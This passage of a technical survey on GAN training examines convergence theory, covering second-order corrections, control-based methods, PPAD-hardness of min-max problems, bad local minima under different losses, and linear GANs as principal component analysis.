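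Convergence is harder at points where f_yy is singular. Zhang and colleagues give the example −x² + xy, whose origin is both a local and a global minimax point. Gradient descent-ascent never converges to it, with or without momentum, even if the players alternate moves. Extragradient and the optimistic method can converge, but only with unequal steps and a discriminator step that isn't small. For extragradient, the discriminator's step must exceed 2 however small the generator's step is; for example, 0.01 for the generator and 3 for the discriminator work. A continuous-time analysis would therefore miss the only regime in which these methods converge. Reducing the learning rate, the usual advice when training is unstable, can prevent convergence at such a point.

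### Corrections from second derivatives

A trial step gathers information about how the update direction changes from place to place. One can also compute this change directly from the Jacobian J of the update direction. In *The Numerics of GANs*, Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger had proposed consensus optimisation, which replaces the update direction by

v − γ∇(½‖v‖²).

The added term pulls both players towards points where v is small. On xy it changes the eigenvalues from ±i to −γ ± i, so training converges if the steps are small enough. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) lists consensus optimisation among the methods with a proof of convergence to a local Nash equilibrium. However, v is also zero at bad resting points, so the method can converge to those too. For −x² + y², the origin is the worst choice for both players. Ordinary training moves away from the origin,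 but consensus optimisation converges to it when γ is above 1/2.

Symplectic gradient adjustment, a method from 2018, is more selective. It splits J into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part A = ½(J − Jᵀ), which is responsible for the rotation, and uses only the latter:

z ← z + h(v + sAv),

where s sets the strength of the correction. Extragradient is a close relative, because v(z + hv) is approximately v + hJv. On xy the symmetric part is zero, and with s = h the two methods take identical steps.

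For a large network, A is too big to store. In *Limited Memory LRSGA Optimizer to Competitive Optimization*, Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2025) introduce LM-LRSGA, which estimates the products it needs from how the gradients changed over the last few steps. A history of ten steps was sufficient in their experiments, and memory use grows only linearly with the number of parameters. They do not prove that the method converges, and they leave a theory for nonconvex games to future work.

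### Feedback from the run itself

In Nowinowski and Krawiec's self-distilling GAN, the feedback pulls the generator towards its averaged weights. This pull vanishes once the generator stops moving, so it does not change the solution.

Their proof adds the average to the Dirac-GAN as a third variable. If both players have speed 1 and the average moves towards the generator at rate r, the eigenvalues solve

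λ³ + (α + r)λ² + f′(0)²λ + r f′(0)² = 0,

where α is the strength of the pull. By a standard test for cubics, the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, all roots have negative real parts if the coefficients are positive and (α + r)f′(0)² > r f′(0)². The second condition reduces to α > 0. When α and r are small, the rotation dies out at a rate of about α/2, and the remaining error fades at about r, as fast as the average forgets old weights. Nowinowski and Krawiec say plainly that this proof, in continuous time and for a linearised two-parameter game, does not establish convergence for image GANs.

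Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Controlled-Minimax*, borrow from control theory. They differentiate the equations of continuous training with respect to time, which gives equations for the acceleration of θ and ψ. They then add a controller that combines damping of strength d, which opposes each player's velocity, with a coupling of strength β, which adds a term in each player's velocity to the other's equation. They prove that if d exceeds 2C, where C bounds the blocks of second derivatives near the solution, the speed of the parameters falls at least as fast as e^(−(d − 2C)t), whatever β is.

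They present this as local exponential stability for general minimax problems, but a bound on the speed shows only that the parameters stop. For the objective xy, C is 1, so d = 3 meets the condition. With β = 0, a run that starts at (1, 0) with the velocity of ordinary training stops at (0.9, 0.3), and nothing in the controlled equations moves it from there to the equilibrium at the origin.

The algorithm that Luo and colleagues run differs from the system they analyse. Written out for xy, one step is

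x ← x − h(1 − d)y + hβx,  y ← y + h(1 − d)x + hβy.

Here d only shortens each player's step, by 10% at d = 0.1. Any damping has to come from β, and whether β damps or amplifies the motion depends on an arbitrary sign convention. With β > 0 the step above spirals outwards, but on −xy, the same game with the sign of y reversed, small steps spiral inwards. In a network, the coupling pairs each generator parameter with the discriminator parameter at the same index, and there is no reason to expect these pairs to have the signs that produce damping. Luo and colleagues report that the method converges on their Dirac-GAN, but acknowledge that the stability of the discrete updates is still an open problem.

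### Results on images

All three of these recent methods improved FID in most of the comparisons their authors ran.

| Method | Data | Baseline | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-LRSGA | MNIST digits | Adam | 19 | 13 |
| LM-LRSGA | Fashion-MNIST clothing | Adam | 35 | 30 |
| Self-distillation | Faces, 256 × 256 | StyleGAN2-ADA | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| Self-distillation | ImageNet, 64 × 64 | StyleGAN-XL | 2.24 | 2.02 |
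| Controlled-Minimax | CIFAR-10 | StyleGAN2-ADA | 3.37 | 2.91 |
| Controlled-Minimax | Cats, 256 × 256 | StyleGAN2-ADA | 10.48 | 8.18 |
| Controlled-Minimax | Faces, 1024 × 1024 | StyleGAN2-ADA | 7.81 | 5.46 |

The gain from LM-LRSGA probably has little to do with rotation. Foglia and colleagues varied the strength of the correction from 0, which switches it off, to 0.2, and FID hardly changed. The learning rate had a larger effect. They also used recorded runs to estimate the largest factor by which training multiplies a small error. At Adam's best learning rate, this factor was 1.06 for LM-LRSGA and 1.48 for Adam. That is an improvement, but both values are above 1, and a run converges only if the factor is below 1.

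The evidence for self-distillation is the broadest. Nowinowski and Krawiec tried nine combinations of pull strength and averaging period on ProjectedGAN, and all nine beat the baseline's 3.90, with a best score of 2.74. Generated images also changed less from one checkpoint to the next, as they should with damping. StyleNAT remains the exception. The StyleGAN-XL baseline is their own rerun, and its original developers had reported 1.51, so the improvement to 2.02 is weak evidence about the best that model can do. Training took 51% to 59% longer on the two convolutional GANs they timed. A version that compares images pixel by pixel added 12% to 18% to training time and kept much of the benefit.

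Controlled-Minimax cut FID by 14% to 30%, but its convergence proof has little bearing on these runs. Luo and colleagues set the damping to at most 0.1 and did not check that this exceeds 2C. The scores in the table are the best of nine settings per data set after seven days of training. On CIFAR-10, one of the nine settings scored 3.45, which was worse than the baseline. In the best CIFAR-10 run, the range of FID over the last day shrank from 0.24 to 0.02, a large change for such small adjustments. But the paper does not report how much the results vary between repeated runs. It also reports no image run with β = 0, which would separate the effect of the coupling from that of a slightly lower learning rate.

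## How far convergence can be guaranteed globally

Nearly all the guarantees described so far are local, meaning that a run returns to a solution if it starts close enough to it. A new GAN starts from random weights, which are rarely close to any solution. Users also want to know whether training settles at a solution from any starting point, and whether that solution is good, with a generator that covers the data. Neither property implies the other. Gradient descent on a function with several valleys settles from almost any starting point, but the valley it reaches may be shallow. The Dirac-GAN has only one resting point, the correct one, but unpenalised training circles it forever.

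### The cost of finding any equilibrium

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) examines how much computation finding an equilibrium can take when f may be any smooth function on a bounded region. An approximate equilibrium is enough, meaning a pair (x*, y*) at which neither player can gain ε or more by moving alone by at most δ. If G bounds the slope of f and L bounds how fast its gradient changes, the difficulty depends on δ.

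- If δ is below ε/G, no move that short can change f by ε, so every point qualifies.
- If δ is below √(2ε/L), a solution always exists. At a point where both gradients vanish, a move of length δ changes f by at most Lδ²/2, which is less than ε. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a resting point, provided one also counts points where a gradient only pushes a player against the edge of the region.
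- If δ spans the whole region, there may be no solution. For (x − y)², with both variables between 0 and 1, the minimiser always wants to match the maximiser, who always wants to move away. Even deciding whether a solution exists is NP-hard.

Their main theorem shows that finding a qualifying point is PPAD-hard when δ is between √(ε/L) and √(2ε/L). The definition is loose in this range. For −x² + y², for example, the origin qualifies even though it is the worst choice for both players.

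PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but where the proof that one exists gives no quick way to find it. In the standard example, arrows join up to 2ⁿ points into lines, with at most one arrow into each point and one out of it. Given the start of one line, the task is to find another point where a line starts or stops. Such a point must exist because a line through finitely many points has to stop somewhere. But the input is a short program that returns a point's neighbours, and following the line can take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in the class, including finding Nash equilibria of general finite games. "Fast" here means polynomial time in the dimension, G, L and 1/ε. Most researchers believe that no PPAD-hard problem has such an algorithm.

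Daskalakis and colleagues also proved a bound that doesn't depend on this belief. An algorithm that only queries the values and gradients of f, as GAN training does, needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of 1/ε, L, G and the dimension. Minimising a function with values between −B and B takes only about BL/ε queries to reach a comparable point. Every step of minimisation lowers f, so the path can never return to an earlier point, whereas a path of improving moves in a game can form a loop.

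The 2020 proof needs constraints that tie the players together. It requires y to stay close to x, but nothing in a GAN forces the discriminator's weights to follow the generator's. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that with such constraints, the problem is PPAD-hard even for bilinear objectives, a family that includes xy, if the two players may have different constraints.

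*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) settled an open question by proving that the problem remains PPAD-hard without the tie, when each variable ranges independently from 0 to 1. This setting is much closer to a GAN with clipped weights. Earlier hardness proofs for Nash equilibria make one player imitate the other, which fails in a zero-sum game because the other player then gains by escaping. The new proof instead assigns each node of a logic circuit a group of variables from each player, and the node's value is 1 if the two groups are far apart and 0 if they are close. An equilibrium may still violate the circuit's rules, but only at a point that solves a second PPAD-hard problem built into the objective. Finding an equilibrium therefore always solves one of the two hard problems.

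### Cycles that attract training

Hardness theorems don't describe what a particular algorithm does when it fails. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, studied this directly and found games in which training settles into a cycle that contains no resting point. One of their examples adds a small term to the xy game:

f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4).

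The update direction is (−y, x + ε(y − y³)), which vanishes only at the origin. In continuous time, the squared distance from the origin changes at rate 2ε(y² − y⁴). For small ε, the path is nearly a circle of radius r, on which y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8. These averages are equal when r² = 4/3. Smaller circles grow and larger ones shrink, so runs that start inside or outside approach a cycle of radius about 1.15.

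Hsieh and colleagues proved that, with noisy gradients and suitably shrinking step sizes, gradient descent-ascent, extragradient and the optimistic method all follow continuous-time training in the long run. The same holds for their alternating versions, including those with several discriminator steps per generator step. If any of these methods starts near an attracting cycle with small enough step sizes, it converges to that cycle with high probability.

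On xy, extragradient's damping weakens as the step size h shrinks. In the modified game, the added term pushes outwards near the origin at a rate that doesn't depend on h, and a short calculation shows that this push outweighs the damping once h falls below about ε. Larger steps would bring extragradient to the origin, but the origin isn't a solution either, because at x = 0 the discriminator does best at y = 1 or y = −1. The sequential solutions are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and neither is a stationary point.

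In a second example, the game has a stable resting point near (0.08, 0.4), but an unstable cycle surrounds it and repels runs from outside, so local stability is of little use to a run that starts there. Hsieh and colleagues call this point desirable, although f curves upward in y there, so it fails the local minimax test. In simulations, Adam and several second-order methods also failed on these games. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such cycles occur in real GANs, and they don't present them as the main cause of failed training.

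### Bad basins on finite data

A training run that converges may still end at a generator that misses part of the data. Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) examined this problem in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* by asking which arrangements of generated points are local minima when the discriminator is optimal for each arrangement. They assume n distinct real points, n generated points that can move freely, and a discriminator that can be any continuous function.

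They used this setup to compare two kinds of loss. A separable loss, such as the 2014 objective, scores each sample on its own. The relativistic paired loss, which R3GAN later adopted, scores each generated point y_i relative to a real partner x_i. The table below gives the values after the best reply for two real points. The 2014 objective is halved so that a perfect match gives −log 2 in both columns.

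| Generated points | Separable loss | Relativistic paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither on a real point | 0 | 0 |
| One on a real point, the other elsewhere | −0.347 | −0.347 if on its own partner, otherwise 0 |
| Both on the same real point | −0.477 | −0.347 |
| One on each real point | −0.693 | −0.693 |

Suppose the generator has collapsed to one mode, with both generated points on x₁. Under the separable loss, the discriminator receives one real and two generated samples at x₁, so it outputs a probability of 1/3 there. At x₂ it can output 1. The value is ¼(log ⅓ + 2 log ⅔) = −0.477. If one generated point moves away, however slightly, the discriminator can classify it as generated and the value rises to −0.347. If both move away, it rises to 0. The collapsed arrangement is therefore a strict local minimum, even though another arrangement reaches −0.693.

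Under the relativistic loss, the pair (x₁, y₁) coincides and contributes −0.347. The pair (x₂, y₂) contributes nothing, because y₂ is at x₁ and the discriminator can score x₂ far above it. The discriminator can do the same wherever y₂ moves until it reaches x₂, so y₂ can leave x₁ without raising the value. When y₂ reaches x₂, the value drops to −0.693.

Sun and colleagues extended both results to n points. There are nⁿ ways to place the generated points on real ones, but only n! of them cover the data. Under the separable loss, each of the other nⁿ − n! arrangements is a bad strict local minimum, so ten points give almost ten billion such minima. Under the relativistic loss, every arrangement has a path to a perfect match along which the value never rises. The proof draws an arrow from each x_i to the position of its partner y_i. Points on closed loops of arrows contribute −(log 2)/n each,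 and all other points contribute nothing. If the match is imperfect, moving some generated point to its own partner forms a new loop, and at most n such moves complete the match.

The bad minima are consistent with the 2014 argument that V has no bad local minima in p_gen, because that argument allows changes that generated samples can't make. A distribution can shift 10% of its probability directly from x₁ to x₂, which lowers V at once, but a generated sample has to move through the space between them, where the discriminator can distinguish it from real data.

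### Evidence from trained networks

Collapse of the predicted kind occurs in training. Sun and colleagues trained small networks on 100 points in two clusters, around 0 and 4. With the separable loss, the discriminator's loss settled for a time near 0.48, the magnitude of the value in the table. At iteration 2,800 the discriminator returned about 1/3 at one cluster and 1 at the other, matching the calculation. The relativistic GAN escaped the collapse after about 800 iterations, roughly three times as fast as the separable GAN. With narrower networks, the relativistic GAN found both clusters in all five runs, while the separable GAN failed to do so within 5,000 iterations in two of five.

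The paper's appendix repeats the calculation for unequal clusters, where the basin is deeper. When two thirds of the data lay in one cluster, the separable GAN stayed collapsed at a loss of about 0.56, again as predicted, while the relativistic GAN reproduced the correct proportions. On handwritten digits with five times as many 7s as 5s, the separable GAN produced only 7s, while 13 of 64 samples from the relativistic GAN were 5s.

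The evidence for photographs is less direct. Sun and colleagues trained spectrally normalised networks on CIFAR-10 with at least three random seeds per setting.

| Channels per layer | FID, separable loss | FID, relativistic paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 20.06 | 19.79 |
| Half | 23.36 | 21.63 |
| Quarter | 44.39 | 31.40 |

They had predicted a larger gap for narrow networks, reasoning that wide ones can escape bad basins more easily. The quarter-width result fits this prediction, and the separable loss's scores at that width also varied much more between seeds, as expected if only some runs got stuck. But FID can't show that a basin was the cause. Taking a running average of the generator's weights improved results with both losses but left most of the gap at the narrower widths, which suggests that circling and bad basins are separate problems. The landscape result may also explain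 why R3GAN covered more StackedMNIST modes with the relativistic loss than with the ordinary one.

### Why the landscape doesn't decide where training goes

A path that never rises is useful only if training can follow it. In the two-point example, the value stays at −0.347 as y₂ moves and drops only when y₂ reaches the end of the path, so the gradient doesn't indicate which way to move. Sun and colleagues note that an algorithm is not guaranteed to find such a path. A real discriminator has a limited slope and spreads the drop over some distance, which probably helps, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

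The landscape analysis also assumes that the discriminator always plays its best response, but in training it lags behind the generator. The Dirac-GAN's objective has one minimum and no bad basins when the discriminator plays its best response, yet training circles that minimum. A bad basin also may not trap a run, because noise from small batches or long enough training can move the generator out of it, and a favorable initialization may avoid it altogether.

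Sun and colleagues extend their results to network weights, but only for networks that can place the n samples anywhere and follow any continuous movement of them. Sufficiently wide networks can meet these conditions. Even for these networks, the results show which paths exist, but not how long gradient descent-ascent would take to find one.

### Wide networks with hidden convexity

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove that training itself reaches an equilibrium, for a restricted class of games. Write F for the output of the minimising network and G for the output of the maximising one. The objective must have the form

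I₁(F) + I₂(F, G) − I₃(G),

where I₁ and I₃ are strongly convex and I₂ is bilinear, meaning linear in each output when the other is fixed. The game is thus convex-concave in what the networks produce, though not in their weights. This is what "hidden" convexity means.

Alternating gradient descent-ascent with suitable fixed step sizes converges to an equilibrium with high probability, and the error shrinks exponentially, under the following conditions. An equilibrium must exist, and the training inputs must be varied enough. Each network must have one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, and its weights must start as random Gaussian numbers with suitably small variance. With n training samples of dimension d, the hidden layer needs on the order of μ²n³/d units, up to logarithmic factors, where μ measures the strength of the hidden convexity.

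The proof requires that changes to each network's weights can move its outputs in every direction, which means the smallest singular value of its Jacobian must stay above zero. A small gradient then implies that a player is close to its best reply, so training can't stall at a bad resting point. Random initialisation and great width ensure that the condition holds at the initial weights and within some distance of them. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis then bound the length of the training path and show that it never leaves this region. They use a measure of progress that general min-max problems lack, a weighted sum of two gaps that measure the distance from equilibrium, and this sum falls at every round.

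A standard GAN does not satisfy the assumptions. Its discriminator takes the generator's output as input and can depend on it in any way the network allows, so the coupling term log(1 − D(G(z))) is neither bilinear in the two outputs nor convex in the generated sample. A generator that returned a probability for every item on a finite list would come closer, because V is linear in those probabilities, but the objective would still need an added regulariser to become strongly convex. The required width is also far greater than that of networks used in practice. For the 60,000 MNIST training images with 784 pixels each, n³/d is about 280 billion hidden units, before including μ² and constants. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis regard the shallow architecture as the main gap between their theorem and practice, but for GANs the form of the objective seems the greater obstacle.

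### How GANs can work despite the hardness results

Under the usual assumption, PPAD-hardness rules out a fast method that works for every smooth objective. The proofs use objectives that encode logic circuits, and the results do not show that an image GAN contains similar structure. Smaller classes of games, such as those with hidden convexity, can be easy to solve.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni's theorem is a worst-case result, so their claim that it gives a fundamental reason why GANs are hard to train is too strong. Gradient descent-ascent fails even on the Dirac-GAN, whose equilibrium is easy to find by hand, so a failed training run is poor evidence that the problem is computationally hard.

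A GAN can also succeed without solving the problem that the theorems describe. The networks that Farnia and Ozdaglar froze had produced good images, although their generators could still lower the objective immediately. Someone training a GAN can try several settings and keep the checkpoint with the best FID without ever reaching an equilibrium. Proofs that GAN training reaches the right distribution from a general starting point cover much simpler models, such as a linear generator and a quadratic discriminator that learn a single Gaussian.

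## Linear GANs and principal component analysis

A linear generator only multiplies its random input by a matrix. It cannot produce realistic photographs, but researchers can calculate the best linear generator exactly and check whether training reaches it. For Gaussian data, principal component analysis (PCA), a much older statistical method, gives this best generator.

### Subspaces, covariance and PCA

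A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set that passes through the origin. A set of vectors spans a subspace if every point in it is a sum of scaled copies of those vectors. In three dimensions, one nonzero vector spans a line, and two that don't lie on the same line span a plane. Data with thousands of measurements per sample often lie close to a subspace of far fewer dimensions, because many of the measurements rise and fall together.

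The covariance matrix K records how measurements vary together. If every measurement has mean zero, the entry in row i and column j is the average product of measurements i and j, so the diagonal holds the variances. The variance of the data along a direction u of length 1 is uᵀKu. PCA finds the direction with the largest variance, then the direction with the largest variance among those at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of K, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …

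Suppose the covariance matrix K has rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). Both measurements have variance 2.5, but the variance is 4 along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 and only 1 at right angles to it. With these two directions as axes, the covariance matrix becomes diag(4, 1), which has 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Keeping only the first coordinate preserves 80% of the total variance of 5. In general, r-PCA keeps the r orthogonal directions with the most variance.

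### The best linear generator

A linear generator computes G(z) = Vz, where z is a vector of r independent standard Gaussian variables and V is here a d × r matrix, not the value of the game. Its samples are Gaussian with covariance VVᵀ and lie in the subspace spanned by the columns of V. If r is smaller than the data dimension d, the generator cannot match data that vary in every direction, so the best generator depends on the distance measure.

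*Understanding GANs* (Feizi, Farnia and colleagues, 2017) uses the squared Wasserstein-2 distance W₂², in which the cost of moving mass from x to y is ‖x − y‖² instead of ‖x − y‖. The paper combines this quadratic cost with a linear generator and Gaussian data, and calls the result the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) setting. It proves that the optimum in this setting is r-PCA, meaning that VVᵀ has the same top r eigenvectors and eigenvalues as K and no variance in any other direction.

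The proof starts by fixing the subspace S in which the generated samples lie. Let x_S be the point of S nearest to a data point x. The difference x − x_S is at right angles to S, so by Pythagoras every generated sample y satisfies

E‖x − y‖² = E‖x − x_S‖² + E‖x_S − y‖².

The last term is zero if the generator reproduces the distribution of x_S, which a linear generator can do because x_S is Gaussian. The cost is then the variance outside S. The best S therefore contains as much of the variance as possible, which is how PCA chooses its directions. The lowest cost is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

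For K = diag(4, 1) and r = 1, V is a single column v = (v₁, v₂), and the cost is 5 + ‖v‖² − 2√(4v₁² + v₂²).

| Generator v | Generated samples | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | First axis, correct variance | 1 |
| (1, 0) | First axis, too narrow | 2 |
| (1.12, 1.12) | Diagonal, best length | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | Second axis, correct variance | 4 |
| (0, 0) | A single point | 5 |

The PCA solution (2, 0) has a loss of 1, the variance of the axis it leaves out. The generator (0, 1) reproduces the second axis perfectly but has a loss of 4, because it leaves out the axis with the larger variance.

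### Objectives that miss the PCA solution

The original GAN objective does not distinguish between these generators. Cho and Suh (2019), in *Wasserstein GAN Can Perform PCA*, showed that if r < d and the discriminator is unrestricted, the Jensen–Shannon divergence equals log 2 for every linear generator, because the generator's samples always lie in a subspace of zero volume. This is the same problem as in the parallel-lines example, but here no linear generator can avoid it. Cho and Suh note that a restricted discriminator can still give useful gradients, so the result doesn't mean that every original GAN must fail on Gaussian data.

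They also proved that the ordinary Wasserstein GAN, whose cost is the plain distance ‖x − y‖, has r-PCA as its optimum when the data are Gaussian and unlimited. The problem again reduces to choosing a subspace, but the quantity to minimise is now E‖x − x_S‖, without the square. An earlier result on robust PCA says that the best subspace consists of the top r eigenvectors of

M = E[xxᵀ/‖x − x_S‖],

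a covariance matrix that gives less weight to points far from S. For Gaussian data, the coordinates along the principal directions are independent and symmetric around zero. M therefore has the same eigenvectors as K, and the top r remain the top r. Without the Gaussian assumption, the reweighting can favour a different subspace.

### A quadratic discriminator and the number of samples

To turn the squared Wasserstein-2 distance into a game, Feizi and colleagues gave the discriminator a symmetric matrix A with positive eigenvalues. The shared objective is

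f(V, A) = Tr[(I − A)K] + Tr[(I − A⁻¹)VVᵀ],

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and I is the identity matrix. In one dimension, with data variance k and generated variance u, this is (1 − a)k + (1 − 1/a)u. The discriminator's best reply is a = √(u/k), which gives (√k − √u)², the squared difference of the two standard deviations. A quadratic discriminator is sufficient because the cheapest way to transport one centred Gaussian onto another is a linear map, and A is the matrix of that map.

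With a finite training set, the sample covariance replaces K, and the optimum of this quadratic GAN is the r-PCA of the sample covariance. Feizi and colleagues give the error as about √(d/n) for n samples, up to logarithmic factors, measured in squared Wasserstein-2 distance. An unrestricted discriminator measures the distance to the individual training points, and the error shrinks only as n^(−2/d). In 32 dimensions, halving √(d/n) takes four times as many samples, while halving n^(−2/d) takes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as many.

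The slow rate persists even for a generator with one parameter. Suppose the data have variance 1 in every direction and the generator's only parameter is a common standard deviation s, so that s = 1 is correct. The transport plan must move a 1/n share of the generated distribution onto each training point. Shrinking s makes each share less spread out, which reduces the transport needed to gather it onto its point. The best s is about W₂²/(2d) below 1, where W₂ is the distance between the training set and the distribution it came from. As with the ordinary Wasserstein distance, this distance stays large unless n grows exponentially with d.

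Zhu, Jiao and Tse (2019), in *Deconstructing Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that with an unrestricted discriminator and Gaussian data, the error, measured as an unsquared distance, cannot shrink faster than about n^(−3/d), where n is the number of samples and d is the dimension of the data. The number of samples needed to reach a given error therefore grows exponentially with d, even when the generator can match the data exactly. In their simulations with 10 and 20 dimensions, the distance between a Gaussian and its samples fell as n^(−1.24/d) with an unrestricted discriminator and as n^(−0.53) with a quadratic one.

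The quadratic discriminator generalises faster because it cannot distinguish distributions with the same covariance. Farnia and Tse (2018), in *A Convex Duality Framework for GANs*, describe this limitation more generally. If the allowed discriminators form a linear space, the GAN minimises the distance from the generated distribution to the nearest distribution that gives every allowed discriminator the same average score as the data does. Restricting the discriminator to quadratics loses no information about centred Gaussians, because the covariance determines the whole distribution.

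### Data that are not Gaussian

Real data are rarely Gaussian, and matching their covariance need not give the closest Gaussian. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *On optimal solutions of classical and sliced Wasserstein GANs with non-Gaussian data*, calculated the optimum for any continuous distribution in one dimension. There the cheapest transport plan matches quantiles, so the median of the data goes to the median of the generated samples, and likewise for every other percentile. For a generator m + sz, the best m is the mean of the data and the best s is

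s = E[x · Φ⁻¹(F(x))],

the average product of each data value with the standard Gaussian value at the same quantile. (F and Φ are the cumulative distribution functions of the data and of a standard Gaussian.) They derived similar formulas for generators that pass z through a ReLU or sigmoid function.

For Gaussian data, the best s is the standard deviation, in agreement with Feizi and colleagues. For a Laplace distribution with variance 1, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, the best s is 0.980. A quadratic GAN would give s = 1, which raises the squared distance by only about 1%. The increase is much larger for distributions Zhu and colleagues constructed, which are almost always 0 but occasionally take a very large value. For these, the quadratic GAN's distance from the data approaches √2 times the smallest achievable, even with unlimited samples. They also proved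 that the distance is at most the PCA error, plus twice the distance from the data to the nearest Gaussian, plus a sampling error that shrinks quickly. No method can reduce the factor of two to one for all the distributions they consider while the sampling error still shrinks that quickly.

In more than one dimension, Huang and colleagues use the sliced Wasserstein distance. They project the data and the generated samples onto a line, compute the distance between the two one-dimensional distributions, and average over all directions of the line. If the coordinates of the data depend only weakly on one another, most projections of high-dimensional data are nearly Gaussian with about the same variance. The sliced distance then approaches zero as d grows if the generator is linear and has that variance in every direction. Computing the variance requires only the average squared length of the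 data points, so the amount of computation grows linearly with d, while for PCA it grows cubically.

This extension is of little use for understanding how a GAN learns a subspace, because a generator with equal variance in every direction does not identify the principal ones. In one experiment, neighbouring coordinates were correlated, yet at 2,000 dimensions the equal-variance generator matched the sliced distance of PCA with all directions kept. The sliced distance was evidently almost insensitive to the correlations. When PCA kept only two thirds of the directions, the equal-variance generator scored better. For the data with independent coordinates, however, every direction has the same variance, so PCA had to discard a third of the variance whichever directions it kept. Data driven by a few strong common factors, for which PCA is most useful, can violate the weak-dependence condition.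 For the ordinary Wasserstein distance, the exact solution for non-Gaussian data still covers only one dimension.

### Standard GANs on Gaussian data

Feizi and colleagues tested whether neural networks find these solutions. They drew 100,000 samples from a 32-dimensional Gaussian and trained two Wasserstein GANs, one with weight clipping and one with a gradient penalty. Each network had three hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. In most runs, the generated covariance was still clearly wrong after 20,000 epochs. Some runs oscillated, and others settled at different poor solutions depending on the initial weights. Replacing ReLU with ELU, a smoother activation function, made the results much worse, for reasons Feizi and colleagues could not explain.

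With a linear generator, the gradient-penalty version stopped oscillating, but both versions still ended at different poor solutions. A quadratic GAN with r = 32 learned the covariance in less than a second on a laptop.

Cho and Suh obtained better results with a linear generator and a discriminator of the same size. Both kinds of Wasserstein GAN came close to the PCA solution within a few hundred iterations. Their learning rate started at least ten times as high and fell tenfold every five epochs, so tuning may explain much of the disagreement, although neither paper tested this. With a larger discriminator and up to a million samples, the remaining gap almost vanished. These runs suggest that training on a finite set leads to the PCA of the sample covariance, which Cho and Suh conjectured but did not prove.

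### Convergence when the generator has full rank

A generator with r = d can match Gaussian data exactly, and the quadratic GAN then provides its own damping. In one dimension, let the generator update its standard deviation v and the discriminator update a. At the solution, v² = k and a = 1, and the eigenvalues of the Jacobian solve

λ² + 2kλ + 4k = 0.

Their real parts are negative for every k > 0. They have the same form as those of the Dirac-GAN with a gradient penalty, but here the damping term 2k comes from the spread of the data, which gives the objective curvature in a.

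Feizi and colleagues proved global convergence for r = d under two sets of conditions. If the players update the matrices VVᵀ and A directly, the game is convex-concave, and a classical theorem guarantees convergence. In the actual GAN, the players instead update V and a factor H, where A = HHᵀ, and the game is generally not convex-concave. The proof for this case assumes that H has full rank and that the sample covariance is the identity matrix. It uses the sum of Tr(M − I − log M) for M = VVᵀ and M = A, which is zero only at the solution. With infinitely small steps, this sum never increases, even when VVᵀ temporarily moves away from the correct covariance.

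The second condition is restrictive because, if the covariance is the identity, all directions have equal variance and a full-rank generator has no subspace to learn. The theorem therefore shows that training learns the right scale, but not that it performs PCA.

### Why training fails below full rank

With r < d, some directions contain no generated samples. In such a direction the objective reduces to (1 − a)k, so the discriminator keeps lowering a towards 0, and 1/a grows without bound. If the PCA generator (2, 0) tilts slightly towards the second direction, its small component there grows at rate 2(1/a − 1), which is 18 at a = 0.1 and 198 at a = 0.01. The generator therefore moves away from the PCA solution faster as the discriminator approaches its best reply.

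Feizi and colleagues avoided the infinity by requiring V and H to span the same subspace. With this constraint, gradient steps never leave the starting subspace, however many each player takes, so training finds the PCA solution only if it starts in the right subspace.

Zhu and colleagues allowed A to be any positive matrix and showed that gradient training can fail even when it starts near the solution. In their counterexample, K = diag(1, 0), and the solution is v = (1, 0), A = diag(1, 0). If the last entry of A is 0.01 instead of 0 and everything else is correct, every update is zero, so the error remains. The generator is still correct at that point, so this proves only that the discriminator may not return to the solution. Stronger evidence comes from a simulation in which every variable was perturbed by 0.0001. The last entry of A rose steadily, while the other variables, including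 the generator's, fluctuated around the solution.

These negative results are compatible with the convergence theorems because the assumptions differ.

| Source | Rank | Training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feizi and colleagues | r = d | Gradient steps on VVᵀ and A | Converges globally |
| Feizi and colleagues | r = d | Gradient steps on V and H, sample covariance I | Converges globally |
| Feizi and colleagues | r < d | Gradient steps, V and H span the same subspace | Stays in the starting subspace |
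| Zhu and colleagues | r = 1, d = 2 | Gradient steps, any positive A | May not return from a nearby start |
| Feizi and colleagues | r = 1 | Generator steps against the best discriminator | Converges to PCA from almost any start |

In the last case, the generator's resting points are the principal directions with the correct variances, and only the top one is stable. At (0, 1) in the example above, moving v by ε towards the first axis lowers the cost by about 3ε², so training moves away from that point unless it starts exactly on the second axis.

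Zhu and colleagues attribute the instability partly to a duality gap, the difference between the game's value when the generator moves first and its value when the discriminator does. For K = diag(4, 1) and r = 1, the value is 1 if the generator moves first. If the discriminator moves first and any eigenvalue of A is below 1, the generator can lower the objective without limit. The discriminator's best choice is therefore A = I, the generator produces nothing, and the value is 0. For r = 1, the gap equals the variance that PCA discards. A game with a gap has no Nash equilibrium, and gradient descent-ascent does not favour the generator-first solution.

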